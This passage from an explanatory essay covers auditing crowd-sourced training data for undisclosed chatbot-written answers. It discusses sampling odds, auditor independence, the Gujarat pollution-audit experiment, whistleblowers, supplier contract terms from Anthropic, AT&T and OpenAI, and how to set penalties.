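The formula changes if the auditor draws workers first. In the invented order, four of the 200 workers used a chatbot for all their answers. An auditor who picked three workers at random and checked all 50 answers from each would do 150 checks but have only a 6% chance of including a chatbot user. Checking one answer from each of 105 workers would raise that chance to 95%. This takes fewer than 149 checks because the auditor never checks the same worker twice.

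The best plan depends on how workers use AI. If each of the 200 workers had used a chatbot for one answer, checking one answer from each of 105 workers would have only an 88% chance of finding any AI answers, while checking three workers in full would be certain to include three. An auditor who doesn't know the pattern could check two or three answers from each of many workers, which also gives more than one chance to recognise a worker who uses a chatbot regularly.

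Finding no AI-made items doesn't show that α is zero. If 149 perfect checks find none, α could plausibly still be nearly 2%. If those checks recognise only 60% of AI-made items, α could plausibly be 3.3%. To rule out an α of 0.1% or more with the same confidence, the auditor would need 2,995 perfect checks. An auditor who recognised only 60% of AI-made answers would miss 80 of the 200 even after checking all 10,000 answers.

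A few positive results are good evidence that the delivery contains AI work, but they give only a rough estimate of its share, α. If the auditor finds three AI-made answers in 149 perfect checks, the best estimate of α is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%.

### Who does the audit

The buyer's staff have the strongest reason to find AI-made items, but they may also be tempted to reject good work to save money. The seller's staff know the platform best and can see process data without sending it to anyone else, but a bad result costs their employer money and may expose their own failure to check. Surveys have the same weakness when supervisors re-contact the households their interviewers visited, because a supervisor who helped to invent the data can also fake the check. DeMatteis and colleagues report that many organisations therefore make these calls from a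 central office.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't solve the problem if the seller chooses and pays that auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, each plant hired its own auditor to measure its pollution. Auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

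For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements after 20% of the auditors' visits, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

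A buyer and seller could copy much of this. Both could pay into a fund, and a third party could assign an auditor whom neither had chosen. Repeating the checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where staff could measure the pollution again, because no similar instrument exists for authorship. Instead, the buyer could add 20 answers of known origin to the sample, half of them AI-generated, and see how many the auditor gets right. The buyer would also have to invent plausible records for these answers, or the auditor would spot them.

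A certificate is a poor substitute for this kind of audit. Op4G had some form of ISO certification, according to a host of Greenbook's market research podcast *When Good Data Goes Bad* (2025).

### Whistleblowers and subcontractors

Some fraud is easier to learn about from an employee than from a sample. A manager who saw a colleague generate 300 answers with AI knows about fraud that 149 checks might miss. But people who work on training data often have little freedom to talk. The contractors who told Cox about AI use on OpenAI projects spoke anonymously because they didn't have permission to talk to the press.

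A buyer can require the seller to let workers and staff report AI use to the auditor, and to promise not to punish them for doing so. Since many workers know a project only by its code name, the task page should include the auditor's contact details. A paid reward might bring more reports, but it could also tempt people to accuse a rival, so the auditor should check the reported work before any penalty is imposed.

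Subcontractors are harder to audit because the buyer usually has no contract with them. The Greenbook podcast's hosts say market research suppliers constantly buy from one another, with little transparency about where responses come from. If a subcontractor refuses to open its records, the seller may be unable to compel it, especially if the work has passed to yet another company.

Such a refusal can make the rest of the audit worthless. If all 200 AI answers come from a subcontractor the auditor can't inspect, checking the other answers won't find any of them. The contract could let the buyer withhold payment for any item whose maker the auditor can't reach. That would give the seller a reason to choose subcontractors who accept inspection, but it could also cost an honest seller money when workers change their phone numbers.

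### What published contracts contain

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is an example of a developer's standard terms for suppliers, and it covers crowd work among other services. Anthropic may inspect work before accepting it and pays only for accepted work. The supplier must keep complete and accurate records. It needs written consent to use subcontractors and remains liable for what they do. Anthropic may examine the delivered work at any time, but the agreement doesn't expressly let it examine the supplier's records or interview workers.

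The agreement also contains no express warranty that people made the work. The supplier does promise to meet the specifications, so if the order specified human writing, supplying AI-written answers would be a breach. Putting this requirement in the order matters because the agreement rules out claims based on other statements made negligently or innocently, such as a salesperson's honest but mistaken assurance that every answer is human-written.

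Anthropic may also be able to act under the confidentiality clause, which forbids suppliers from sharing confidential information with other providers of large language models without consent. A worker who pasted a confidential prompt into another company's chatbot would probably put the supplier in breach. Anthropic could then end the contract immediately, and the agreement's limit on damages would not apply. Anthropic would still need evidence that the worker had pasted the prompt.

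Other companies publish terms that a data buyer could adapt. AT&T's *Supplier Artificial Intelligence Requirements* allow suppliers to use only approved generative AI tools for their work and prohibit external ones such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) apply to all people, systems and processes that handle its confidential data, and a buyer could use similar wording to extend inspection rights to everyone who produces or reviews an item.

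### Terms that make cheating unprofitable

Contract terms can deter cheating by making the seller more likely to be caught or by increasing what it loses if caught. If the contract defines which AI help is permitted, the buyer is more likely to be able to prove a breach, because the seller can't argue that a banned tool was only a grammar checker. The definition also protects honest sellers, because their workers know what they may use.

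If the seller warrants that people made every item, the buyer can bring a claim over AI use without proving that the seller knew about it. This gives the seller a reason to review the work, but it also makes an honest seller pay when a worker deceives it. If the seller promises only that it is not aware of any AI use, it is safer for the seller not to check.

Inspection rights and record retention also raise the chance of catching undisclosed AI use. The inspection rights must also appear in the seller's contracts with its subcontractors, and the seller must keep records for longer than the buyer needs to find a problem. To limit the privacy risk to workers, the contract could require the seller to keep typing totals for a full year but detailed logs only until the audit ends.

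The seller's loss depends heavily on whether the penalty covers the whole delivery or only the items the auditor finds. With α at 2%, an auditor who does 149 checks and recognises 60% of AI answers will find about 1.8 AI answers on average. Refunding those would cost the seller about $18, while skipping its own review saves $10,000. The contract should therefore let the buyer apply the sample's result to the whole delivery, or make the seller pay for a full check.

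That audit has an 83% chance of finding at least one AI answer. If one finding triggers a penalty, the penalty must be about $12,000 ($10,000 / 0.83) to make skipping the review unprofitable. That is far more than the $1,200 cost of redoing the 200 answers, but far less than a full refund. If the buyer audits only one delivery in five, the penalty must rise to about $60,000.

More audits without a dependable penalty may achieve little. In a separate part of the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues increased government inspections from about two to four a year. Officials cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from any punishment.

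Large penalties are dangerous for honest sellers if a single mistaken finding can trigger them. Suppose the auditor wrongly classifies 0.2% of human answers as AI-generated. An entirely human delivery would then have a 26% chance of at least one false finding in 149 checks. If the penalty is a full refund, the honest seller's expected loss would be about $26,000, nearly all of the $30,000 profit on the order.

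*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* notes that in the standard economic model, a single check is enough if the person being checked is indifferent to risk. But a small seller would worry about a one in four chance of losing $100,000, so it would either raise its price or turn down the order. A dishonest seller that expected to close next year might accept.

A better rule is to check more items and require several findings. If the auditor checks 500 answers and the penalty applies only after five findings, the honest seller's risk of a penalty falls from 26% to about 0.4%, while a seller with an α of 2% still has an 83% chance of one. However, at $30 each, the extra 351 checks would add more than $10,000 to the cost of the audit, so a buyer would probably audit only some deliveries this way.

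A tolerated share, such as 1%, allows for chatbot users the seller can't catch. A seller could deliberately use AI up to the limit, but replacing 100 answers would gain it only $540. The bigger problem is telling whether a seller has exceeded the limit. With the five-finding rule, a seller at exactly 1% would face a penalty 37% of the time. Raising the threshold to nine findings would cut that to about 2%, but a seller at 2% would then face a penalty only about 27% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 1% from 2% would take a much larger audit, or results combined from several deliveries.

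In many countries, courts may refuse to enforce a fixed penalty that is out of proportion to the buyer's interest, so the contract should explain how the parties set the amount. Anthropic's agreement limits most liability to the total the supplier has earned or is due under it, which would leave room for a $60,000 penalty on a $100,000 order. It also excludes indirect losses, which would probably include a spoiled training run, although the limits do not apply to fraud. An article in the National Law Review recommends higher limits for specified kinds of harm in contracts with AI vendors, as a compromise between the ordinary limit and no limit. A buyer of test sets might want such a limit, since a bad test can cause losses much larger than its price.

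Holding back part of the payment makes it easier to collect a penalty, because the buyer already has the money. If the buyer keeps $20,000 for 60 days, a seller that borrows at 12% a year pays about $400 in interest. An established company can afford that, but a small subcontractor may not be able to pay its workers until the money arrives. The contract should require the seller to pay workers on time anyway. It should also require the buyer to release the money automatically if it has not reported a problem by the deadline. During those 60 days, the seller or an accused worker should be able to ask a second auditor to repeat the disputed checks.
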